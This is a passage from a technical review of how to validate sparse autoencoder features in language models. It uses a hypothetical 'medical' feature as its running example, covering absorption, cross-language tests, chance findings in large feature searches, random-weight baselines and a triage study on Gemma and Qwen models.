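| One with direction $\mathbf{d}$ and one with direction $\mathbf{e}$, each at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One with direction $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$, at $\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 |

Using one feature lowers the penalty whether it counts active features or adds up their activations, so training favours it. But the broad feature then has to be off for fractures, or the reconstruction would include $\mathbf{d}$ twice. The encoder can do this by scoring the state against $\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{e}$ instead of $\mathbf{d}$. The score is 1 for other conditions and $1-1=0$ for a fracture. The broad feature's decoder direction is still $\mathbf{d}$, so someone looking at the tokens it promotes would think it covers every condition.

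Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only alongside a second, broader feature, the SAE's feature for the broader one stopped firing whenever both were present.

A real case occurs in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" information.

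To check that the model uses the information that "short" starts with S, the researchers prompted it to name the word's first letter and removed features one at a time. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for "S" over the other letters. The effect disappeared when they took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction and repeated the test. So the model still had this information, although the feature that seemed to represent it was off.

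Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published SAEs and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

The next table shows what might happen in medicine. The dictionaries are hypothetical.

| Word | Small dictionary | After splitting | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
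| pneumonia | condition feature | infection feature | condition feature |
| melanoma | condition feature | tumour feature | condition feature |
| fracture | condition feature | fracture feature | fracture feature |

A short test can miss absorption. If narrower features have absorbed 10% of the terms that a broad feature should cover, a test with three randomly chosen terms has a 73% chance of including none of them. A test needs 29 terms for a 95% chance of including at least one. The missing terms may also be common ones, because a separate feature for a common word reduces the sparsity penalty more often. A feature for medical conditions could therefore fire on "melanoma" but not on "cancer".

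When a supposedly broad feature doesn't fire on a term, the experimenter can test for absorption by training a linear probe for the concept and checking whether another feature contributes to the probe's direction on that term. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts full absorption when the main features are all off and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the state's component along that direction. It applies the measure to families of concepts in GPT-2 as well as to first letters, so a list of diseases could probably be another family.

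### The same meaning in two scripts

Medical wording also varies between languages. Serbian is useful for testing this because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. An experimenter can therefore change the characters while keeping the words, grammar and meaning.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded them, and native speakers checked and corrected the rewordings. The main model, Gemma 3 27B, is larger than the other models discussed here, but Karne reports the same pattern in Gemma 3 1B and 12B.

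Karne selected features that had an automatic label about content and fired at the last token of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. If the label is right, the feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it did not.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
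| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. However, the selection favours English and Russian, because every feature had already fired on another version of the sentence in each of those languages. Karne therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper limit.

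The difference between the two Serbian scripts is stronger evidence, since neither script was used to select the features. The difference is negligible at layer 16, but at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne suggests this is because Serbian Cyrillic is rarer in training data. That explanation fits the order of the miss rates but is untested.

Feature 8424 in layer 40, labelled "diseases and conditions", fires on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic but not in Serbian Latin. When a feature fires on only one of the two Serbian scripts, it usually misses the rarer one, Cyrillic, but this medical feature misses Latin.

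Some of the misses reflect wrong labels rather than features that fire inconsistently. Karne inspected 60 of them and found that the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label doesn't describe.

The results for reworded English are the most relevant to whether a feature covers both clinical and lay wording, but they probably understate the problem. Karne instructed Claude to keep technical terms unchanged, so a reworded sentence about tachycardia would still contain "tachycardia", and the test wouldn't show whether the feature also fires on "his heart was racing". A medical version of the experiment would need to replace the terms as well as the words around them. It should also record activations at every token, because Karne's test leaves out any feature that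 fires on the name of a disease but is off by the end of the sentence.

### When no single feature covers the domain

The model may still represent medicine even if every candidate feature misses much of the medical wording. Several features could each cover part of the domain, or the SAE may have no feature for the relevant direction. Karne's data illustrate the first possibility. Individual features often miss a particular version of a sentence, but an English sentence and a reworded Russian version still had 39% of their active features in common on average across layers, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

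Linear probes can show whether the information is present. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary probes used the model's internal state at the last token. The SAE probes used the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

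For each task, the researchers chose the probe that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on new data. They did this once with only ordinary probes and once with SAE probes added. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC. Adding them also gave no overall benefit when training data was scarce, when one class was rare or when some training labels were wrong. The main results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

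When the SAE probes used features max-pooled over the whole text, they beat the ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% without pooling. Much of this apparent advantage came from having more tokens. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won on only 8.7% of tasks.

The tasks include several medical ones, such as identifying three types of cancer and three classes of disease, and detecting phrases such as "blood pressure" and "clinical trials". Kantamneni and colleagues give results on two of these tasks for nine probing methods, some with SAE features and some without. Every method had an AUC between 0.98 and 1.00 for colon cancer, but between 0.50 and 0.69 for diseases of the digestive system. Texts about colon cancer presumably often name it, so the high scores don't show that the probes respond to meaning. The low scores on digestive diseases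 aren't specific to SAEs, since the methods without SAE features also did poorly.

A non-medical task shows more clearly how a feature can fail. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature didn't fire at all on the French phrase. A feature for "blood pressure" could have the same limitation, and an English test set would not reveal it.

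Newer SAEs have not clearly closed the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published up to December 2024 and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. More recent work has tried to change how dictionaries represent related concepts. For example, *Tree SAE* trains features to form hierarchies. The Temporal SAEs described earlier gave better probes for a text's subject than two other kinds of SAE, but outperforming other SAEs does not show that an SAE can match a probe on the model's full internal state.

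For a medical feature that misses much of its domain, comparing three probes on the same texts would help identify the reason.

| Probe uses | Several features share the domain | The SAE lacks the direction | The model lacks the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | poor | poor | poor |
| Many features | good | poor | poor |
| The full internal state | good | good | poor |

In experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes improved on almost every task, usually gradually, as they used more features. This suggests that the information needed for a task is often spread across several features. Probes that used the full internal state did slightly better, which suggests that the SAE also loses some information, or that even 128 features don't capture all of it.

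The texts for all three probes need the same lexical and format controls as a test of one feature. If the probe on the full internal state does poorly, the model may still have the information, because a linear probe can't read information stored in a more complicated form.

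## Ruling out chance when thousands of features are searched

A test with too few prompts can select the wrong feature even if the prompts are well matched, because some of a dictionary's thousands of features will fit any pattern by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, as the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries do, and each feature fires on any given prompt with a probability of one half, whether or not the prompt is medical. An experimenter runs ten medical prompts and ten others, then keeps the features that fire on at least 70% of the medical prompts and at most 10% of the others.

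To pass, a feature has to fire on at least seven medical prompts. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally likely patterns of firing over ten prompts. Of these, 120 have exactly seven firings, 45 have eight, ten have nine and one has ten:

$$P(X \ge 7) = \frac{120+45+10+1}{1{,}024} \approx 0.172$$

It also has to fire on no more than one of the other prompts:

$$P(Y \le 1) = \frac{1+10}{1{,}024} \approx 0.0107$$

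Multiplying the two gives 0.00185, or one in 542. Among 16,384 features, about 30 therefore pass, all by coincidence.

With 60 medical prompts and 30 others, the same percentages require at least 42 firings and at most three:

$$P(X \ge 42) \approx 0.0013, \qquad P(Y \le 3) = \frac{1+30+435+4{,}060}{2^{30}} \approx 0.0000042$$

The expected number of lucky features falls to 0.00009, so only about one search in 11,000 would turn one up.

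Searching more features produces more chance matches. With ten prompts of each kind, about 790 features would pass by chance across the smallest dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and about 1,900 would in a single dictionary of a million features. Real medical features would be hard to find among them. If the original dictionary also had ten real medical features, each firing on 80% of medical prompts and 5% of others, about eight would pass. The experimenter would then have about 38 candidates, roughly four in five of which had passed by chance.

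### Where the coin toss is unrealistic

Real features fire at very different rates, and the number that pass by chance depends heavily on the rate. The table shows how many of 16,384 unrelated features would pass with ten prompts of each kind if every feature fired at the same rate.

| Share of prompts on which each feature fires | Expected number passing by luck |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 5 |
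| 30% | 26 |
| 40% | 42 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 70% | 1.5 |

Most SAE features fire on far fewer than 10% of tokens, but with max-pooling the rate per prompt is much higher. Feature 4613 in Gemma 2 2B fires on about one token in 230, so it would fire at least once in 35% of 100-token passages if its firings were independent. Real firings cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but many features can still reach the dangerous range on long prompts.

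Prompts aren't independent either, so the number of separate texts matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose the 60 medical prompts are 12 cases, each written five ways, and the 30 others are six texts, each written five ways. If a feature fires on either all five versions of a text or none, it passes only if it fires on at least nine of the 12 cases and none of the six other texts. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.073 × 0.016, so about 19 features pass by luck instead of almost none.

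Adding prompts also doesn't remove a shared confound. If every medical prompt contains "patient" and no other prompt does, a feature that responds to that word will pass whether there are ten prompts or 10,000. A larger sample is stronger evidence that the feature separates the two groups, but it may still do so because of that one word.

### Testing on new prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose features on one set of prompts and test them on another. In the example with 38 candidates, about six of the eight real features would pass a second test on ten new medical prompts and ten other new prompts, while the expected number passing by chance would be 0.06. New prompts also correct inflated scores. A feature that fires on half of all prompts may have been selected because it happened to fire on eight of ten medical ones, and its rate on new prompts will tend to return to half.

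Kantamneni and colleagues followed this rule when they compared probes, using at least 100 separate test examples for each task. They warn that training probes on many SAEs and picking the one with the best test score could make SAEs look better than they are, because the test data would then be part of the search. For two models, the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the same prompts to select features and to test them, so those results lack this protection.

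The split has to keep related prompts together. If three versions of a case are in the first set and two are in the second, a feature that happens to fire on that case will pass in both sets. Splitting also can't expose a confound that both sets share, so the second set should ideally come from different templates, authors or sources.

### Shuffling the labels

Another approach is to measure how many features the search finds by chance. The experimenter keeps every activation as it is, randomly reassigns the labels "medical" and "other" to the prompts, and repeats the whole search. If the real labels yield 38 features and shuffled labels usually yield about 30, chance could account for most of the 38. Unlike the coin-toss calculation, this method uses the features' actual firing rates and preserves any correlations between features.

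A claim about one feature should be tested by comparing that feature's score with the best score in each shuffled search. With ten medical and ten other texts, about 1.7 of 16,384 unrelated features would be expected to reach an AUC of 0.95 or more, assuming no ties, so a feature found by searching the dictionary could score that high by coincidence. With 60 medical and 30 other texts, the best unrelated feature would typically reach only about 0.75.

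A rough answer needs few shuffles. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the smallest p-value $B$ random draws can give is $1/(B+1)$, which is below 0.05 with 20 draws. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance is at work.) Versions of the same case should share one label in each shuffle, and labels should be swapped within minimal pairs. Shuffling can rule out luck but not confounds such as the word "patient", because it breaks that word's link to the labels along with every other link.

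### Correcting for many comparisons

The Bonferroni correction accounts for the size of the search by dividing the usual p-value limit of 0.05 by the number of features, which gives about 0.000003 for 16,384 features. With ten medical and ten non-medical prompts, even a feature that fires on every medical prompt and no others would fail. That is one of 184,756 possible ways to fire on exactly ten of the 20 prompts, so its p-value is about 0.0000054. With 11 prompts of each kind, such a feature would pass.

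The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features selected, not the chance of making any. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/16{,}384$. All features up to that rank pass. With ten prompts of each kind, a single perfect feature would still fail, but two would both pass because the limit at rank 2 is 0.0000061.

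*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that left out a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. It checks whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and several do at p < 0.05. These correlations are weak, and a correction should remove them.

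But a probe trained on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on, presumably because words such as "awful" are still distinguishable after passing through random layers. Statistical corrections can't screen out this result, since the signal is real even though the network has learned nothing.

### Random features of the same strength

The experimenter can also compare a candidate with, say, 1,000 features picked at random from those in the same dictionary that fire about as often and as strongly on neutral text. All of them get the same test. If 200 separate the medical prompts as well as the candidate does, its result is unremarkable for a feature this active. The matching should use neutral text because matching on medical text would tend to select other medical features.

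Comparing a candidate feature with random features of similar activation strength is most useful for interventions. Removing a feature with an activation of 500 may disturb the model's output more than removing one with an activation of 5, regardless of what either represents. The matched random features show how much disturbance to expect from strength alone. However, if the candidate was the best of 16,384 features, comparing it with 1,000 that nobody selected gives it an unfair advantage. The candidate should be scored on new prompts, or the random features should go through an equivalent search.

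### Fixing the rule in advance

None of these methods accounts for choices that the experimenter makes after seeing the results. Two ways of pooling, five thresholds and 26 layers give 260 versions of the analysis. Even ten independent versions, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing down the threshold, pooling method, layer and pass mark before running the test prompts.

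Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued more generally that researchers should treat their intuitions about a network as a starting point for clear hypotheses that could turn out false. The prediction that feature 4613 will exceed an activation of 20 on at least 42 of 60 specified passages and at most three of 30 others is easier to refute than the claim that it "responds to medicine". A fixed rule can still be a bad one, for example if the passages share a confound. Fixing a rule also needn't restrict exploration, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

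### Features found in models with random weights

The random BERT raises the question of whether an SAE would find convincing features in a language model that had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the fixed list of numbers that represents each token before the first layer) and randomized the other weights. A third version used Pythia's weights from before training.

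They also needed a control that should fail, so they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared. The same word therefore never had the same embedding twice.

A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing and detection. Labels for the trained and random models got similar scores, while those for the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the internal states of trained and random models about equally well. The gap in label scores was wider in the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M, than in the larger ones.

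Heap and colleagues calculated one measure that did separate them, the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. It is zero if the feature fires on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. The table shows averages over the 16 randomly sampled features that they print for each version of Pythia-6.9B. A fuzzing score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Version | Fuzzing score | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
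|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Sixteen features is a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the larger comparison. In the trained model, features in later layers respond to more tokens, while features in the random models respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

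Two of the printed features from the random model with trained embeddings have labels that mention medicine. Feature 10636 in layer 28 is labelled "Titles or nouns referring to medical professionals or maternal figures" and has a fuzzing score of 0.90. All five of its printed examples contain "mother", as in the Queen Mother, the French mother sauces and Mother's Day. Feature 10064 in layer 16 has a vaguer label about nouns "often related to medicine, commerce, or everyday life" and a score of 0.67. It fires on "blind" in a sentence about totally blind people, but also in one about blind marking of students' work.

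A random model can produce such features because its weights, though random, are fixed. Each time "patient" appears, it starts from the same embedding, which the random layers transform in a consistent way. The layers also add something from the surrounding words, but they don't erase the embedding. The resulting states share a direction, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. This feature would separate hospital notes from football reports better than chance because "patient" is common in hospital notes. The separation would reflect a property of the text rather than anything the model had learned about patients.

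In a fully random model, "tachycardia" is no more likely to be close to "neuropathy" than to "easement", so a feature covering many medical words would be surprising. It would be less surprising in the version with trained embeddings, because training may have given related words similar embeddings. A medical feature that appears in that version but not in the fully random one could reflect learned knowledge, though only about individual words. A feature in the trained model would show that the later layers add something only if it did better than the version with trained embeddings on tests that depend on context, such as telling apart the different meanings of "discharge".

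Heap and colleagues argue that high average label scores don't show that SAEs have found learned features, and they recommend random models as a routine comparison. They don't conclude that SAEs fail to find such features in trained models. They tested only the Pythia family, with one main dataset and one model writing the labels. They also note that label scores had distinguished a trained model from a random one in Anthropic's earlier work on one-layer transformers.

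A critic in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* objects that features for single tokens are the easiest kind to label, since "activates on this token" is simple to predict. The critic still considers the paper a valid contribution. The objection explains the result more than it refutes it. If simple word detectors get high scores, then a high score for a medical label can't show that a feature is more than a word detector. This applies to O'Neill and colleagues, who judged their medical SAEs partly by detection scores. Training the same SAEs on a random version of Gemma would show how much of those scores comes from medical words being easy to label. (They also used human evaluations, which would need the same comparison.)

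Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used a trained language model and kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. In one version, they froze every feature's decoder direction at its starting value and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Korznikov and colleagues report label scores of 0.87 for these restricted SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones, with similarly small gaps in probing and in editing the model's output.

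The version with movable directions is a weaker check than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6, which is large in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. The paper's test on artificial data is more relevant to rare medical terms. That data had 3,200 known true features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

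### Different training runs, different features

An SAE's training also starts from random weights, so a medical feature may depend on those starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed that set the starting weights differed.

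Since features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

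Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Shared features had higher label scores on average, but a specialized and apparently well-described feature can be missing from another training run.

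Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features shared. The 42% figure therefore can't be applied directly to Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, which use L1, or to Gemma Scope's, which use JumpReLU.

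These results limit what we can conclude about a model from one feature. If feature 4613 passes every test on new prompts, the claim about that feature in that dictionary holds. The claim that Gemma 2 2B has a single unit for medicine needs more evidence, because another dictionary might divide the same information among features for drugs, symptoms and hospitals. Failing to find a matching feature in another dictionary wouldn't show that the original was a coincidence, since both dictionaries could describe the same internal states in different ways.

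A stronger test would be to train several SAEs from different seeds, repeat the search in each and run the best candidates on the same new prompts. If every SAE yields a feature, and these features fire at similar rates to one another on each contrast group, the result probably reflects the model or the text rather than one training run. The random-weight comparison is still needed to distinguish the model from the text, because a detector for the word "patient" could reappear with every seed. Gemma Scope alone can't provide the different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so similar medical features in neighbouring layers are not independent confirmation.

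## Prompt format, position and whether the model uses the feature

A feature's response to medical text may depend on whether the text appears alone in the prompt or is followed by an instruction and a list of answer options. A feature can also respond reliably to medical text without affecting the model's answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues closely examined the effect of format in their study of patients' descriptions of symptoms. There is less evidence on whether models use such features, and it is more mixed.

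### One clinical text with two endings

The study concerns triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Earlier evaluations found that language models often recommend too little urgency when they have to pick a letter, but can perform differently when they answer the same cases in free text. The researchers wanted to know whether the format changes how a model processes the case or only how it reaches its final answer.

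Each of the 60 cases is a patient's message that ends by asking how soon to seek care. The free-text prompt ends there, while the multiple-choice prompt adds an instruction to answer with one letter, followed by four options: monitor the problem, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Two language models judged which option each free-text answer matched.

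| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, letters reassigned | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 75.4% | 68.3% |

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because either of two neighbouring letters counts as correct in half the cases, and a model that always recommended care within 24–48 hours would score 63%.

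The low score of the 4B model comes mostly from the layout of the options. When the researchers tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters to the options, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points. The model kept its original recommendation 64.5% of the time but its original letter only 22% of the time, so it wasn't simply favouring one letter. Any experiment that judges a feature by whether the answer letter changes has to allow for the effect of layout.

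### Choosing the medical features

The researchers used three medical features in each layer. For layer 29 of the 4B model, they took the features from their earlier work, which had compared medical and non-medical questions from the MMLU exam collection in English, Spanish and French. The medical questions covered anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine, and the non-medical ones covered philosophy, world religions and global facts. Using three languages makes it unlikely that the features detect particular English words. The researchers also checked that the features fire on medical text other than exam questions.

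For the 12B model and Qwen, the researchers compared the 60 free-text triage prompts with 30 non-medical prompts they wrote. The features in these two models were therefore not tested on new prompts. The non-medical prompts imitate a patient's conversational tone. In one, someone asks whether to worry about a newly adopted cat that has hidden under the bed for three days, and in another, someone asks why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow. Both describe a problem and request advice, which makes them better controls than football reports.

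The non-medical prompts don't control for length. Each is only a few short sentences, while the clinical text in the paper's check of the Gemma tokenizer is 255 tokens long. With max-pooling, that difference alone can raise a feature's scores on the medical prompts. The non-medical prompts also contain few measurements or test results, which are common in the triage cases.

The three features for the 4B model fire in both formats on only 30, 44 and 26 of the 60 cases. In six cases, none of them fires in either format, including one where the correct answer is the emergency room. The 4B model still gave the right free-text answer in at least two of those six, so it can sometimes answer correctly without these features.

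### What identical openings guarantee

The medical features had almost the same scores in both formats, mostly because the models process text from left to right. The clinical text comes first in both versions, so every feature must have the same activations on it, apart from small numerical errors. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the model represents the case in the same way whatever the format.

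With max-pooling, a feature's score differs between the formats only if its highest activation falls on the added text. The two features below are invented examples.

| Feature | Peak in the clinical text | Peak in the answer options | Free-text score | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3,000 | 600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| J | 800 | 2,400 | 800 | 2,400 |

Feature H has the same score in both formats even though it also fires on the options. The comparison therefore shows where a feature peaks but not whether the format changes how the model represents the case.

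Fraile Navarro and colleagues added several controls for this problem. In one, they masked everything except the shared clinical text and compared the medical features with 30 random features of similar average activation. The table gives the relative difference between a feature's scores in the two formats, which is zero when the scores are equal.

| Model and layer | Medical, whole prompt | Random, whole prompt | Medical, clinical text only | Random, clinical text only |
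|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 29 | 0.004 | 0.276 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 31 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 31 | 0.026 | 0.128 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Over the clinical text alone, both groups of features barely change between formats, as they must. Over the whole prompt, the random features change much more because many of them peak on the instruction or the options. The gap remained when the researchers redrew the random features 1,000 times. For the 4B model, it also remained when they used only random features that fire on at least a quarter of the prompts.

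The researchers report that the medical features peak inside the clinical text in 98.3% to 100% of combinations of case and feature. For the 4B model the figure is 99.4%, or 179 of 180 combinations. But in the table of activations for that model, the features fire in only 106 of the 180 with multiple choice and 100 with free text, so the percentage seems to include combinations in which the feature never fires and has no real peak. Where the features fire in both formats, their scores differ by at most 8.2%, and usually by less than 1%, so the conclusion probably holds for those cases.

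This result is modest but useful, because the options contain words such as "doctor" and "ER", and a feature that detected such words might have peaked there. The features found in layer 24 of the 12B model behave more like such word detectors. They changed more between formats than the random features did, and the researchers explain that the selection at that depth favours features for medical words, which also respond to the options. The same selection rule therefore found features in a middle layer of this model that seem to follow medical words, and features in a later layer that seem to follow the clinical description.

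The random features are a weak comparison because they weren't selected for firing on the patient's message. A stronger test would add answer options to a cookery question and check whether features that respond to cookery also peak before the options. If they do, stability across formats is a general property of topic features. Putting the options before the clinical text would test whether format affects the features, because the model's internal states on that text could then differ.

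### The token where the model chooses its answer

The model chooses its answer letter at the last token of the prompt. At that token, the three medical features had zero activation in all 60 multiple-choice cases in each of the three models. A feature can therefore fire strongly on a patient's message and be inactive when the model answers.

None of the medical features was among the 20 most active features at the last token in either the multiple-choice or the free-text version, so we cannot conclude that the multiple-choice format suppresses them. Features that peak on clinical words may be inactive at the end of most prompts, whatever the format.

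The researchers also estimated how much each feature at this token pushes the model towards each letter. This linear projection works like the lists of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia. For feature $f$ and letter $\ell$, the contribution is

$$c(f,\ell) = a_f\,(\mathbf{d}_f \cdot \mathbf{u}_\ell)$$

Here $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $\mathbf{d}_f$ is its decoder direction, and $\mathbf{u}_\ell$ is the vector that converts the model's internal state into a score for the letter. A feature with an activation of 200 and a dot product of 0.01 for B adds 2 to B's score.

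The medical features are inactive ($a_f$ is zero), so their contribution is zero by definition. Features that peak after the clinical text, on the instruction or the options, account for 93.2% of the total absolute contribution in the 4B model and 91.9% in the 12B model. These features may represent more than format. The options specify how soon to see a doctor, so a feature that peaks on "24–48 hours" could represent urgency. The researchers say they don't yet know what these features encode.

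The projection also leaves out later layers, the final rescaling of the internal state and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. It can't detect indirect effects either. A medical feature active on the clinical text could influence the answer, because the model's attention mechanism copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Different features may represent that information at the last token.

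Another method suggests that some medical information does reach the last token. The researchers applied a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an internal state in words, to layer 32 of the 12B model. At the end of the clinical text, all 60 descriptions were mainly about medicine. At the last token of the multiple-choice prompt, all 60 were mainly about the quiz format but mentioned medicine in passing. The descriptions are generated by a language model and could include guesses, but they are a reason not to treat three inactive features as proof that medical information is absent.

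### Recognizing medicine and judging the case

A feature that fires equally on a sore throat and a heart attack can be an excellent detector of medical text, but the model can't use it for triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to distinguish emergencies from other cases. The table gives the probes' ROC-AUC, with multiple choice first and free text second.

| Model | On the clinical text | At the last token of the prompt |
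|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

The models' internal states differ clearly between emergencies and other cases as the models process the message. The close agreement between formats is again unsurprising. With only 60 cases, the probes could also rely on a few telling phrases, such as "chest pain", and the study has no matched prompts to rule this out.

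The fall at the last token is statistically significant for the 12B model and Qwen but not for the 4B model. It happens in both formats, so the multiple-choice format can't be the only cause.

For Qwen, the probe at the last token does no better than chance, yet the model's answers seem to depend on urgency. With multiple choice, Qwen was right in 62% of the mildest cases and 75% of the most urgent ones. No letter is correct for both groups, so if its answers didn't depend on urgency, the two rates could add up to more than 100% only by luck. There were only eight mild cases, so this could be luck. Alternatively, Qwen could retrieve the information from the clinical text in its last few layers, or store it at the last token in a form that a linear probe can't read.

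### What the triage study changed

The triage study intervened only in the 4B model, and only on format. It removed three features that are most active on tokens in the answer options, such as "next" in "the next few weeks" and the equals signs after the letters. It also steered the model by subtracting the average difference between the internal states for the two formats. Removing the features changed none of the 60 multiple-choice answers, and steering changed two, each from one acceptable answer to another.

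The changes to the model's internal state were small. Removing the three features altered it by about 0.4% of its size on an average token and 11% on the most affected tokens. The strongest steering altered it by 6.7%. The researchers confirmed that their code was making the changes, and they judge that removing the features altered the state too little to change the answers.

These results don't directly show whether the model uses its medical features for triage, because the researchers did not alter those features. The best evidence comes from their earlier work with exam questions. They report that removing the three medical features from the 4B model "substantially" lowered its accuracy on medical questions in all three languages but did not affect its accuracy on non-medical ones. The triage paper gives no figures for this and mentions no comparison with random features of the same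 strength. Still, the finding suggests that the model relies on the features for some medical tasks.

### A null result on medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) steered features connected with medical risk and found no effect. They gave 400 messages and clinical notes to Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged the hazard in 65 of the 144 cases and missed it in 79, but a linear probe on the model's internal state separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

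The researchers trained an SAE on layer 14 and found 3,695 features that were significantly associated with hazards. They set the top features to their average activation in the cases the model had flagged, or to twice that. If these features controlled the reply, this steering should have made the model flag more hazards. It corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 successes.

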